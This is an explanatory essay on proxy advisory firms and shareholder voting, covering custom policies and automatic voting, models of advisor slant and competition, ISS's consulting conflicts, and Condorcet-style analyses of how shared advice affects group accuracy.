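Here X is the part of the proposal's value that every shareholder shares, Y is a feature that only some shareholders care about, and β is how much this fund cares about it. The fund knows neither X nor Y for certain. In the researchers' example, a director sits on too many boards, which makes X low, but the board oversees environmental and social issues well, which makes Y high. If X is −2 and Y is 3, a fund with a β of 0 should oppose the director, while a fund with a β of 1 should support the director, since −2 + 3 = 1.

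Before the voting season, the fund decides whether to pay for a custom policy. The benchmark recommendation gives it an imperfect estimate of X alone, while a custom recommendation gives it an imperfect estimate of X + βY. The fund then decides for each proposal whether to pay for its own research, which produces better estimates of both X and Y. If it does no research, it follows its recommendation.

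A custom policy is worth buying if the fund's views differ from the advisor's, if it holds shares in many companies to which the same policy can apply, or if its stakes are large. The data are consistent with this. Funds with custom policies held shares in 51 companies on average, compared with 40 for other funds, and their votes disagreed more consistently with Glass Lewis.

The model also predicts that a custom policy will affect research in two ways. It replaces some research, because the fund no longer has to study each ballot to learn about Y. And it can redirect research towards contentious proposals, because the fund has more time for them and can have the platform flag them. Even without a flag, a custom recommendation that contradicts the benchmark suggests that the proposal may deserve a closer look.

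### Manual votes as a sign of attention

To test these predictions, Hu and colleagues used manual submission of a ballot as a sign that someone had paid attention. They treated a ballot as automatic if the platform received it on the fund's chosen date or four days before the meeting, and as manual if it came on any other day.

Funds without custom policies provide a check on this measure, because their ballots start out filled with the benchmark. These funds departed from the benchmark on about 25% of their manual ballots, compared with under 5% of their automatic ones. Funds also voted manually more often when there was more to consider. The rate of manual voting was about six percentage points higher when Glass Lewis opposed management on at least one item, and more than 13 points higher for special meetings, which companies call outside the annual schedule.

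The measure is useful but imperfect, because someone who read a pre-filled ballot, agreed with all of it and let the platform send it would look inattentive. People who pay attention often do agree, since about three-quarters of the manual ballots matched the benchmark on every item.

There is direct evidence that custom policies replace attention to individual votes. Among funds that voted by hand less than 10% of the time, those with custom policies departed from the benchmark on roughly 20% of ballots, compared with about 5% for those without. Funds with custom policies could disagree with Glass Lewis without doing anything at the time of the vote. Within fund families where only some funds had custom policies, those funds were 14 percentage points less likely to vote by hand than the others, although this result rests on only a few families.

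The evidence that custom policies redirect attention is less certain. Customizing funds increased their manual voting by 5 percentage points more than other funds did when Glass Lewis opposed management, and by 2.2 points more when ISS did. Perhaps funds that care more about voting both write custom policies and look harder at disputed meetings. Hu and colleagues partly address this objection by comparing funds with the same overall rate of manual voting, and they find that customizing funds devoted more of their manual votes to contentious meetings. But funds chose whether to customize, so those that did might have voted this way without a custom policy.

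The data end in 2017, cover only Glass Lewis's platform, and record which funds had custom policies mainly as of 2022. Only one institution changed its status between 2020 and 2022, so switching seems to have been rare. ISS's clients seem similar. ISS reports that 86% of the voted shares it processed in 2022 were linked to custom policies.

### Who wrote the rule?

A fund can vote automatically and still disagree with the benchmark often. About 1.4% of the funds in Hu and colleagues' data used ready-made policies that Glass Lewis writes for clients with a particular outlook, including a Catholic policy, an environmental and social policy, and a labour-oriented policy called Taft-Hartley. These funds' automatic ballots matched the benchmark only about half the time, yet the funds seldom voted by hand on more than 5% to 7% of ballots, even at contentious meetings. They are among the most mechanical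 voters in the data, but a count based on agreement with the benchmark would miss them.

Many institutions write some voting rules themselves and leave the rest to their advisor. The State of Wisconsin Investment Board, which invests public pension money, withholds its vote from a chief executive who also chairs the company's board, unless that person founded the company. Where it has no rule, its written policy is generally to follow its advisor, ISS. On restrictions on directors' non-compete agreements, it matched ISS in all 275 votes over five years. The Manhattan Institute counts such topics as robo-voting and puts them at 34% of the topics the Investment Board votes on. The Investment Board told the SEC that it decides votes using its own guidelines and routinely opposes its advisor. On a topic where the votes always match, it may have deferred to ISS or applied a rule of its own that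 always gave the same answer.

When a client has written the rule, automatic voting applies a decision the client has already made, though the advisor still has some discretion in judging whether the facts meet the rule's conditions, such as whether a director is independent of the company. A client that uses a ready-made policy has chosen a general outlook but not the specific rules. When a client has accepted the benchmark policy without reviewing it, the advisor decides both the rule and how it applies.

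Some clients review the benchmark before accepting it. Segall Bryant & Hamill's policy requires it to review ISS's guidelines every year, so its 99.7% agreement may reflect a judgment about the guidelines, even if nobody examines each proposal. In remarks quoted by Ervine, SEC Commissioner Uyeda said that what matters is whether the shareholder made an "independent decision". It is unclear whether adopting a whole policy months before anyone has seen the proposals would count as one.

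Glass Lewis's clients with no custom policy made up 45% of its client institutions but held only about 10% of the shares by value. Larger clients also relied on Glass Lewis's judgment wherever they had left the benchmark unchanged, and agreement rates cannot show how much of that judgment they had examined first.

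## Whose preferences does a voting recommendation reflect?

Proxy advisors describe their policies as "an aggregation of institutional investor preferences", a phrase that Câmara and colleagues take from a 2019 study by Hayne and Vance. But those preferences conflict: one fund may want a company to cut its emissions even if profits fall, while another may want the profits. Câmara and colleagues model how an advisor interested only in money would combine such preferences. The advisor in their model has no political views and no consulting business, yet its advice still favours some clients over others.

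### How an advisor chooses its slant

In the model, every proposal has a financial return r and a social return s, such as lower emissions. Each fund puts a weight θ, between 0 and 1, on the social return. The proposal is therefore worth

θs + (1 − θ)r

to that fund, which would vote for it if the total were positive. But the fund doesn't know r or s. The advisor investigates and sends back only a yes or a no, using a weight of its own, α. It recommends a yes whenever αs + (1 − α)r is positive. This α is the advice's slant, the relative weight that it gives to competing goals.

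A fund would prefer an advisor whose α equals its own θ, but slanted advice is still better than none. When both returns are positive or both are negative, the advice is right whatever its slant. The fund votes wrongly only on some of the proposals where the two returns conflict, and it can't identify those from a yes-or-no recommendation. So it buys the advice and follows it, knowing about the slant.

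Funds also differ in how much they care about casting the vote they would want to cast, which the model calls λ. Trillium, an asset manager that specializes in socially responsible investment, has displayed 13 years of its votes on its website, and its λ is presumably high. A small index fund may hardly care. The most a fund will pay for advice with slant α is

λ[θVₛ(α) + (1 − θ)Vᵣ(α)]

where Vₛ and Vᵣ are the average social and financial returns from voting as the advice recommends. A higher α raises the first and lowers the second.

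Suppose there is one advisor, which negotiates a separate price with each fund and charges each the most it will pay. Its revenue is the sum of the expression above over all funds. That sum is proportional to what one imaginary fund would pay, if the imaginary fund's θ were the average of everyone's, with each fund counted in proportion to its λ. The advisor earns most by giving this imaginary fund its favourite slant:

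α* = E[λθ] / E[λ] = E[θ] + cov(λ,θ) / E[λ]

E stands for the average across funds. The covariance, cov(λ,θ), is positive if funds with strong social goals also tend to care more about their voting records. Câmara and colleagues do not measure the covariance, but they expect it to be positive because socially responsible funds advertise their votes and politicians watch how public pension funds vote.

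Charging each client a separate price lets the advisor collect more from a client that cares more, which gives it a reason to please that client. An advisor that had to charge everyone the same price would worry more about the clients closest to leaving.

### The average client and the median client

A majority vote among fully informed funds would follow the median fund, with funds ordered by θ and weighted by their shares. If the median fund favours a proposal with a high social return, every fund with a higher θ does too, and together they have a majority. The same reasoning works in the other direction. How far the other funds are from the median does not affect the vote, but it does affect an average.

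Take three funds with equal shareholdings and θ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If all three care equally about their votes, the advisor chooses the plain average, 0.4, although the median is 0.2. Now let the third fund care three times as much as each of the others. The weighted average is

(0.1 + 0.2 + 3 × 0.9) / 5 = 0.6

A proposal with a social return of 1 and a financial return of −1 is worth −0.8 to the first fund, −0.6 to the second and +0.8 to the third, so two of the three would reject it if they knew the facts. The advisor's own valuation is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so it recommends voting yes. All three funds follow the recommendation and the proposal passes unanimously, so the voting record shows no disagreement.

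Whether this result is bad depends on the standard. Câmara and colleagues judge elections by how closely they match what an informed majority would choose. They also point out that the single advisor's choice maximizes the total value that funds get from expressing their views, which a utilitarian might prefer to majority rule. The utilitarian argument is weaker than it looks because λ measures how much a fund cares about its voting record. A fund may care because the record attracts customers, so λ may be a poor measure of how strongly its investors feel.

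The formula also predicts that if outside scrutiny makes every fund care more, E[λ] rises and the advisor's slant shrinks. In the example, adding 2 to each fund's λ raises the values from 1, 1 and 3 to 3, 3 and 5. The slant drops from 0.6 to about 0.49, just enough for the advisor to oppose the proposal.

### When a second advisor enters

Two advisors selling identical advice would undercut each other until neither made any profit, so they offer different advice. Each serves one end of the market and tailors its advice to the weighted average of its own clients' preferences. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Proxy Adviser Competition Affects the Quality of Advice*, a summary by the model's creators, likens this to competition pushing news outlets towards opposite political sides.

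For the three funds above, one advisor would serve the first two with a slant of 0.15 and the other the third with a slant of 0.9. The median fund would then get advice very close to its own view, and the proposal would fail by two votes to one. But if the middle fund's θ is 0.5 instead of 0.2, a second advisor does harm. A single advisor would choose a slant of 0.5, exactly the median, but with two advisors the middle fund has to share one with a neighbour, which moves the advice it gets away from its own view.

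| Funds' θ | Third fund's λ | One advisor | Two advisors | Median fund's θ | Slant the median fund gets from two advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | Same as others | 0.4 | 0.15 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 (closer) |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | Three times others | 0.6 | 0.15 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 (closer) |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Same as others | 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 (further away) |

(In the last row, slants of 0.1 and 0.7 would be just as likely.) A proposal with a social return of 3 and a financial return of −2 shows how the collective decision can get worse. The funds at 0.5 and 0.9 would both support it if informed, and a single advisor would recommend it. But the advisor at 0.3 opposes it, two funds follow its advice, and the proposal fails. Individual votes have still improved, and the funds as a group get more value from their advice than before, because each fund is closer to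 its advisor on average.

Adding a third or fourth advisor can also help or hurt. The problem disappears only when there are as many advisors as kinds of fund. Each fund then gets advice that fits it exactly, prices fall to zero, and elections turn out as if everyone were informed. Custom policies could have the same effect on votes in the model, though a few firms selling many policies would charge more than many firms selling one each.

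### Where ISS and Glass Lewis stand

*Investor Ideology* (Bolton, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses votes to place investors on a map. The method, which political scientists developed for the US Congress, assumes that an investor usually votes for the outcome closer to its ideal position, and estimates the positions that best predict the votes. The study covers 229 mutual fund families and 37 public pension funds voting on 15,035 proposals in fiscal year 2012.

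Social responsibility divided investors more than anything else. Most pension funds were on the left, meaning they supported social and environmental proposals, and the largest mutual funds were on the right. ISS was in the centre, to the left of most mutual funds. Glass Lewis was centre-right, near BlackRock and Vanguard. Investors also differed on a second dimension, how strictly shareholders should discipline management, and Glass Lewis was stricter than most mutual funds.

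These positions are fairly consistent with the model. The two advisors have not converged, and since the largest mutual funds are on the right, a median weighted by shares would probably lie to the right of ISS. The map may understate that distance, because a fund that follows ISS automatically will appear to share its views. But an advisor whose managers had left-leaning opinions could end up in the same position, so we cannot tell from the map why ISS is there.

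Câmara and colleagues add their own test, using 4,254 shareholder proposals from 2008 to 2021. They argue that advisors with different slants should disagree mostly about environmental and social proposals, where the two kinds of return are more likely to conflict. ISS and Glass Lewis disagreed on 46% of these proposals, compared with 16% of governance proposals.

The contrast is weaker when the governance proposals are separated by type. Nearly half of them concerned three reforms on which the advisors almost always agreed: electing the whole board every year, requiring directors to win a majority of votes, and removing supermajority rules. The advisors split on about 29% of the remaining governance proposals. They split on 43% of proposals for an independent chair, slightly more than the 40% for climate change proposals. Perhaps they disagree wherever investors have not settled a question,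 whether or not it involves social goals.

### Funds that looked up the company

Advice that reflects a client's preferences should lead the client to vote as it would have after doing its own research. Matsusaka and Shu (2022) tested this in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, using more than six million votes by 155 mutual fund families between 2004 and 2017. They counted a fund family as informed about a company if it had downloaded the company's proxy statement from Edgar, the SEC's website for filings, before the meeting. They compared informed funds and advised funds with funds that were neither.

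Informed funds were less supportive than uninformed funds on nine of ten common topics, by 24.5 percentage points on average. ISS's clients differed from uninformed funds in the opposite direction from informed funds on seven of the ten topics, while Glass Lewis's clients differed in the same direction as informed funds on six. Across all the elections, Glass Lewis's advice matched the direction of a fund's own research 54% of the time, and ISS's did so 47% of the time.

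Matsusaka and Shu conclude that ISS's advice was often worse than no information, but ISS's figure of 47% is close to the 50% that chance would produce. Some of these item-by-item comparisons rest on only a few votes, and the resulting noise would pull both advisors' figures towards 50%. The result is much stronger for some topics. On proposals about corporate lobbying, ISS's advice pointed away from the informed vote 72% of the time.

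A fund might look up a company because it already has doubts about a proposal, or the funds that do research might already be friendlier to management. When Matsusaka and Shu compared votes by the same fund in the same year, the effect of looking up a company shrank but remained negative on nine of the ten topics. Funds that visited Edgar were no more likely to back management's directors or proposals, but they were 8.7 points more likely to side with management on shareholder proposals. That could reflect a bias or what they learned from their reading.

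There is also some evidence that the advice itself moves votes. When nineteen funds changed advisors because another fund family bought them, their votes shifted with the new advisor. The researchers acknowledge that this is a small sample.

Matsusaka and Shu suggest that many funds pay for advice that leads them away from their own views because they are really buying the voting platform and protection from regulators. They cite an estimate by Shu, based on several large public pension funds, that ISS charged an average of $161,000 for casting votes and $69,000 for advice. A fund that cares little how it votes will not leave its advisor because the advice is slanted. Socially responsible funds cast only about 5% of the votes in the data, but they care a great deal how they vote. They also have an extra reason to press ISS for favourable recommendations, because 16.5% of ISS's clients followed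 its advice at least 99% of the time.

ISS's advice usually moved votes in the direction socially responsible funds preferred, but their preferences probably cannot explain the whole pattern. Socially responsible funds also became less supportive after research, by 7 to 8 points, which left their support roughly level with that of ordinary funds that had done no research. If ISS had recommended what socially responsible funds would want once informed, its advice would therefore have left ordinary clients' support about where it was. But its advice was associated with higher support on most of the ten topics, so something else was probably raising support too, or ISS was responding to what socially responsible funds asked for before they had studied the proposals.

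### Companies that buy consulting from ISS

ISS sells advice to investors and, through a separate business, consulting to the companies whose proposals it evaluates. *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* (Li, 2016) tests for favouritism by examining what happened when Glass Lewis, which has no such consulting business, began to cover a company. Investors could then compare the two firms' recommendations, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

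After Glass Lewis arrived, ISS's support for its likely consulting clients fell more than its support for other companies. The difference was clearest for executive pay and governance proposals, and weaker for directors standing unopposed, where ISS's published rules leave it less discretion. Even if ISS had supported its clients because good advice improved their proposals, that would not explain why its support for them fell more once it had a competitor.

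Li had to guess which companies were ISS clients, and treated the 1,000 largest in the Russell 3000 share index as likely ones. ISS does not publish its client list, and Lux and colleagues explain that a confidentiality agreement barred Li from using it for research. Large companies differ from small ones in many other ways, and Glass Lewis was more likely to cover companies where investors were already voting against ISS's advice. The study is good evidence that competition changed ISS's behaviour at large companies, but weaker evidence about the motive.

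Câmara and colleagues cite Li's study to support their theory, interpreting it as evidence that ISS moved away from a new centrist competitor. Li's results fit that interpretation poorly. If ISS had changed its position on social goals, its advice on social proposals should have changed too, but Li found no effect there.

ISS replies that a firewall separates the two businesses, with barriers to sharing information, rules on contact with companies, and pay arrangements that do not reward analysts for consulting sales. Lux and colleagues object that a firewall cannot remove the parent firm's interest in both sources of revenue. They cite Axcelis, a chip equipment maker, which says ISS opposed its plan for paying employees in shares and then offered to help it model alternatives. Garmin, the maker of navigation devices, complained of a poor governance assessment that came with little explanation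 and the prospect of a large consulting fee. A consulting conflict could slant advice in either direction. These two cases suggest an incentive to treat companies harshly and then sell them help, whereas Li's findings suggest leniency towards companies that have already paid.

### The value of a close vote

An advisor could have a reason to slant its recommendations even if it had no consulting business and all its clients wanted the same thing. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2021) models a vote in which every shareholder wants the company's value to rise. The advisor sells a detailed research report, but its recommendation becomes public, as often happens when the press or the side it favors announces it. A shareholder will pay for the report only if that shareholder's vote might decide the result, so nobody has a reason to buy it when everyone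 expects a proposal to pass easily.

The advisor therefore gains from making votes close. If people expect most proposals to be good, it does this by opposing every bad proposal and some good ones. Shareholders who see only the recommendation cannot tell whether a proposal it opposes is good or bad, so their votes split and the advisor's report becomes worth buying.

Suppose a company has 25 shareholders, each with a 10% chance of buying the report, and 95 of every 100 proposals are good. The paper's formulas imply that the advisor does best by opposing about 13 of the 100, the five bad ones and eight good ones. A proposal it opposes has a 62% chance of being good, low enough to leave shareholders unsure. The advisor cannot oppose many more good proposals, because shareholders know its policy and would start to discount its opposition. The other 87 proposals get a positive recommendation,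 and everyone votes for them.

The advisor's report stays accurate because subscribers pay for accuracy. A simple rule lets the advisor oppose a good candidate without contradicting that report. For example, ISS generally opposes directors who sit on more than five public company boards. It can report that such a director has long experience and light duties elsewhere, and still recommend voting against them under the rule.

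This incentive depends on shareholders initially leaning one way. If they think a proposal is as likely to be good as bad, the vote will be close anyway, and the advisor does best by making a recommendation that contains no information. The incentive also weakens if many investors oppose a proposal for ideological reasons, because their opposition already makes the result uncertain.

The theory fits Malenko and Shen's finding that votes on pay were closer when ISS opposed the package. It also fits the fact that ISS often supports shareholder proposals that rarely win. But the pay votes would also be closer if ISS opposed only doubtful packages, and ISS could be supporting those proposals because its advice leans towards socially minded clients.

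The advice on proposals to elect the whole board every year counts against the theory. Matsusaka and Shu found that 97% of fund votes supported this change, so an advisor seeking controversy should sometimes have opposed it. But in Câmara and colleagues' data, ISS and Glass Lewis did not disagree on any of the 695 shareholder proposals about it, which suggests that both routinely supported it.

### Which objections advisors respond to

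Shu finds that advisors are more likely to change a recommendation when many investors voted against the previous one. This is true of single items, such as a particular director, and of whole subjects, such as climate proposals. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that advisors impose fixed views of their own. In Câmara and colleagues' model, a firm that follows its customers would be expected to behave this way.

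Companies have much less success. Ertimur (2025) studied the public replies that companies file after an advisor opposes their executive pay. Only about 11% of these companies file one, and advisors switch to supporting the pay package after 8% of those replies, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the companies whose pay they oppose. Shareholder support rises by more than 20% when the advisor switches, but a reply that fails to change the recommendation does not improve the vote.

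Glass Lewis states that its role is "not to persuade investors" to vote in any particular way. *Are Proxy Advisors Really a Problem* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) reports that both firms also answer critics by pointing to clients' custom guidelines. That answer is fair for clients whose guidelines cover the question at hand, but it does not apply to clients that use the benchmark.

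Those clients also can't easily correct the benchmark through the process Shu describes, because an advisor can see that investors disagree only if they vote against its advice. A fund that lets the platform submit the benchmark recommendations appears to agree with all of them, whatever it would have thought of the proposals. The advisor therefore learns most from clients that check their ballots, who may be the same clients that Câmara and colleagues expect it to favour because they care more about their votes.

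## Does relying on the same advice make group decisions worse?

Advice can lead a group to the wrong decision even when its members' goals don't conflict and the advisor is unbiased. Suppose all of a company's shareholders want its value to rise and differ only in what they know. If they vote on a proposal that will either raise or lower that value, each vote is either right or wrong, and the group does well if the majority is usually right.

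### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785, for a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem's two conditions. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, above 50%, and voters must be right or wrong independently, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. If both conditions hold, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and that likelihood approaches 100% as the group grows.

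Majority votes quickly become more accurate as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 83% with 21 and 98% with 101 (Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner, 2026, *When do proxy advisors improve corporate decisions?*).

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but their errors are still not independent if they have all read the same misleading document. This can happen when funds each study the same company's proxy statement. If the statement misled most of its readers one time in ten, the majority's accuracy could not rise much above 90%, however many funds voted. The 98% figure is therefore an ideal, and comparing advised voters with it makes advice look somewhat worse than it is.

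### Twenty voters copy an advisor

If 20 of the 101 voters stop using their own judgment and follow an advisor who is right 70% of the time, each of the 20 is right more often than before, but the group's accuracy falls from 98% to about 80%.

A correct decision needs 51 correct votes. When the advisor is right, the 20 copiers provide 20 of them, and the other 81 voters have to provide only 31. They provide about 49 on average, so the group is almost certain to be right. When the advisor is wrong, the other 81 have to provide all 51, slightly more than their average. They manage this about 34% of the time. The group's accuracy is therefore

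0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.34 ≈ 0.80

If 40 of 101 voters copy a mistaken advisor, a correct majority requires 51 of the other 61 to vote correctly. On average only about 37 of them do, and they almost never reach 51, so the group is almost never right when the advisor is wrong.

| Voters who copy | Correct votes the others need if the advisor is wrong | Chance they get them | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
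| 0 | – | – | 98% |
| 10 | 51 of 91 | 81% | 94% |
| 20 | 51 of 81 | 34% | 80% |
| 40 | 51 of 61 | Under 0.1% | 70% |

A minority can decide the result because the independent votes largely cancel out. Of the 81 independent voters, about 49 are right and 32 are wrong, so the correct side leads by only about 16 votes. Twenty votes cast together for the wrong side are enough to overcome that lead.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives the general limit. Let Δp be the gap between a voter's chance of being right and of being wrong, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A large group remains reliable, however bad the advisor, as long as the share of voters who follow the advisor is below

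Δp / (1 + Δp) = 0.2 / 1.2 = 1/6

When exactly one-sixth of the voters follow the advisor, their votes equal the expected lead for the right answer among the other five-sixths (5/6 × 0.2 = 1/6). If a larger share follows the advisor, adding voters makes the group less likely to be right. With a fifth of the voters following the advisor, a group of 101 is right about 80% of the time, but a group of many thousands would be right only about 70% of the time. The independent voters sometimes outvote a mistaken bloc by luck in the smaller group, but not in a very large one.

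Karge also converts the limit into a correlation between votes. If the advisor is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation equals the square of the share of voters who follow the advisor, so a share of one-sixth corresponds to a correlation of 1/36, or about 0.03. Someone checking a set of votes for dependence could easily miss a correlation that small.

Copying also makes agreement less informative. A group of 101 copiers would be unanimously wrong 30% of the time, which would practically never happen with 101 independent voters. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) warn people who consult several AI models that agreement among them is likewise less informative when the models tend to make similar errors.

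### Why shareholders buy weak advice

The example assumes that people copy the same advice. *Proxy Advisory Firms: The Economics of Selling Information to Voters* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) explains why well-informed, rational shareholders might copy it too much. In the paper's model, a single advisor sets a fee for its recommendation. Each shareholder then buys the recommendation, pays for its own research, or does neither and votes at random. The advisor is unbiased, and everyone knows how accurate it is.

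A shareholder's vote changes the outcome only if the other votes are tied. Suppose research and advice cost the same, research is right 65% of the time and the advisor is right 66% of the time. If the other shareholders either follow the advisor or vote at random, a tie is no evidence of whether the advisor is right this time. The shareholder therefore does best to buy the advice, even if many others have already bought it. For the group, one more copy of the advisor's opinion is worth less than a fresh opinion that is nearly as accurate. But most of the benefit of a fresh opinion would go to the other shareholders, so the shareholder has little reason to provide one. A sole owner would take the whole benefit into account and choose correctly.

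A 2016 draft of the paper works through a case with 35 shareholders. Research is right 65% of the time and costs 1.5% of the amount at stake for each shareholder. Without an advisor, shareholders do research until it stops being worthwhile, which happens when about 45% of them are doing it. A vote then decides the outcome about 10% of the time, and research makes it 15 percentage points more likely to be correct than a coin flip. The value of research is

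0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015

which equals its cost. The next table adds advisors of different quality to this case, using the draft's formulas. The numbers of shareholders are averages.

| Advisor | Do research | Buy advice | Vote at random | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 19 | 79% |
| Right 75% of the time | 0 | 7 | 28 | 70% |
| Always right | 0 | 6 | 29 | 84% |

The advisor in the second row is more accurate than any shareholder's research, yet it makes the group's decisions worse. It sets its fee just low enough that research no longer pays, so seven copies of the advisor's opinion replace sixteen separate opinions.

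The third row shows the opposite problem. If all 35 shareholders bought advice that was always right, the group would always be right. But as more shareholders follow the advisor, close votes become rarer, so each shareholder will pay less for the advice. The advisor earns most by charging about six shareholders a high fee, which leaves the rest to vote without information. In this case, the advisor improves decisions only if it is right more than 92% of the time. If research costs half as much, the group does so well on its own that even a perfect advisor doesn't help.

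The model implies that lowering the advisor's fees can make group decisions better or worse. Lower fees help if no shareholders are doing research, because following the advisor beats voting at random. If some shareholders still do research, lower fees can make decisions worse by leading them to stop. Publishing the advisor's accuracy can have the same effect if the advice is accurate enough for shareholders to use it in place of their own research, but too inaccurate to improve the result.

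Overreliance is probably the more realistic of the two problems. Malenko and Malenko note that a large fraction of institutions seem to subscribe to at least one advisor, which suggests that fees are not very high. But overreliance can only occur if shareholders would do research without an advisor. That is plausible for a big asset manager, but much less so for a small fund that stands to gain a few dollars from voting correctly. If nobody would have done any research, advice can only help in this model.

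### When the board and the advisor disagree

Malenko and Malenko's uninformed shareholders vote at random. Real ones have a better option, which is to vote with the board. Buechel and colleagues build their model around this option, and they reach a more favourable conclusion about advisors. (One of them, Wagner, chaired a non-profit proxy advisor until 2019.)

In the main example, the board's proposals are right 75% of the time, the advisor is right 70% of the time and a shareholder's own research is right 60% of the time. Before any research, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the board's proposal. Research that is right 60% of the time changes those odds by a factor of 1.5, so a shareholder whose research contradicts the board still faces odds of 2 to 1 in the board's favour and should vote with the board. This is still true if the other shareholders have done research and their votes are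 tied, because their findings cancel out. Since research could never change a shareholder's vote, nobody does any. Everyone approves every proposal, and the group is right 75% of the time whether it has three members or a thousand.

The advisor can change this by disagreeing with the board, which cuts the odds in favour of the proposal from 3:1 to about 1.3:1. A shareholder whose research also points against the proposal now has reason to vote no, so research is worth doing. When the advisor agrees with the board, shareholders approve the proposal without doing more research.

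The board and the advisor are both right 52.5% of the time, and they disagree 40% of the time. With 101 shareholders, the group's accuracy is

0.525 + 0.4 × 0.979 ≈ 0.917

up from 75% without the advisor. It can never exceed 92.5% in this example, because 7.5% of the time the board and the advisor are both wrong and nobody checks.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the board knows at least as much as any single shareholder, which is why shareholders do no research for the advisor to crowd out. If the board's proposals were barely better than coin flips, all 101 shareholders would do research, and their vote would be right 98% of the time. They would stop doing research if an advisor offered advice more accurate than one shareholder's research. If they all behaved alike, they would then approve whatever the board proposed, and accuracy would fall to about 50%. They would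 not all follow the advisor, because no single vote would then change the outcome and each shareholder could save the advisor's fee.

The second assumption is that the advice arrives before shareholders decide whether to do research. If it comes later, disagreement can't prompt them to investigate. If the board is well informed, shareholders then go back to approving everything and are right 75% of the time. A fund that lets its platform submit the ballot as soon as the recommendation arrives gives up the chance to investigate, even if the advice came early.

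The advisor also has to be roughly as accurate as the board. In the example, its accuracy must be between about 67% and 82%. A less accurate advisor can't cast enough doubt on the proposal, while a more accurate advisor's advice is too reliable for research to matter. Outside this range, the group's accuracy returns to 75% if all the shareholders behave alike.

Buechel and colleagues also let shareholders specialize, with some doing research and others following the board or the advisor. In that case, an advisor whose advice comes first never reduces accuracy. This result is weaker than it seems because it assumes that shareholders settle on the best available pattern of behaviour, which could include ignoring the advisor. Real shareholders may not coordinate so well.

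The cost of research is a bigger difficulty. With 21 shareholders, the group would benefit if each did research costing up to 1.25% of the total value at stake. But each will do it only if it costs less than about 0.008% of that value, because a shareholder pays the full cost and gets only a small share of the gain. Buechel and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is restrictive. Their mechanism is most believable for important votes at companies where at least some shareholders can investigate cheaply.

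### Evidence on research and company value

The two models differ mainly on what shareholders would do without an advisor. Nobody can observe that directly, so the available tests rely on indirect evidence.

Hu and colleagues found that manual voting rose when Glass Lewis opposed management, which supports the idea that disagreement prompts a closer look. But a proposal that Glass Lewis objects to might have attracted attention anyway.

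The evidence for crowding out is also indirect. Malenko and Malenko cite a 2018 study by Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry, in which institutions that downloaded more companies' voting documents were significantly less likely to vote with ISS. Institutions may do less research because they rely on ISS, which would be crowding out. But their research may also lead them to disagree with ISS, in which case the result is not evidence of crowding out.

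Calluzzo and Dudley (2019), in *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm*, test how ISS's influence affects company value. They measure that influence by the proportion of a company's shares held by mutual funds that have usually voted with ISS. Between 2004 and 2016, when ISS opposed a management proposal, a one-standard-deviation increase in this proportion was associated with 2.0% fewer votes for management and a 1.8% lower pass rate.

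If advice crowds out research, ISS's influence should do the most harm at companies with large shareholders, who have a reason to do research. Calluzzo and Dudley find some evidence of this harm, but it depends on the statistical specification, and they conclude overall that ISS's influence neither harms nor benefits these companies. Among the 20% of companies with the least concentrated ownership, where few shareholders would do research anyway, a one-standard-deviation increase in ISS's influence was associated with a 7.4% higher Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets.

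This pattern fits Malenko and Malenko's theory, but 7.4% is a very large effect for a measure associated with such small changes in votes. Companies may also change their policies to satisfy ISS before a vote, which could add to the effect. Even so, part of the difference probably comes from the kind of company that ISS-following funds buy. The researchers did not observe the funds' research or what the same companies would have been worth with other owners.

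Share price reactions are mixed too. According to the 2016 draft, Alexander and colleagues (2010) found that ISS's support for the challengers in a proxy contest came with an abnormal return of 3.8%, part of which seemed to reflect information about the challengers' value to the company. Calluzzo and Dudley cite a 2013 study by Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal in which share prices fell when companies changed their pay practices to fit ISS's guidelines. ISS could therefore be well informed about contests and still give poor advice on pay. None of these studies measures how often ISS's recommendations are right, which both models depend on.

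### When a common advisor helps a group

The effect of shared advice depends most on what the followers would have done without it. If all 101 voters flip coins, the group is right half the time. If 20 of them instead copy the advisor who is right 70% of the time, the group's accuracy rises to about 69%, a gain of 19 percentage points. The same bloc lowered the group's accuracy by 18 points when it replaced independent judgments.

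The size of the group also matters. Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the correct decision 68% of the time, so they would do slightly better by following the advisor. Seven such voters reach it 71% of the time and would do slightly better on their own. A small committee can therefore be right to defer to an expert whom a large electorate should not follow as a bloc.

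Shared influence does not always damage a group's judgment. In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994), Estlund argues that having opinion leaders doesn't by itself determine whether votes are independent, and that deferring to them can make a majority more reliable under some conditions. In experiments by Centola, described in Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017), people revised their first answers. Groups in which everyone was equally influential became much more accurate, while control groups did not improve. Centola attributes the gain to people correcting each other's mistakes, and considers social influence dangerous once a group has opinion leaders. A common advisor is therefore safer if some members still form their own views and can outvote it, or if a second source of similar quality can disagree with it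 early enough for people to investigate. But Buechel and colleagues point out that adding a third equally good source removes the reason to investigate, because it breaks the tie between the first two.

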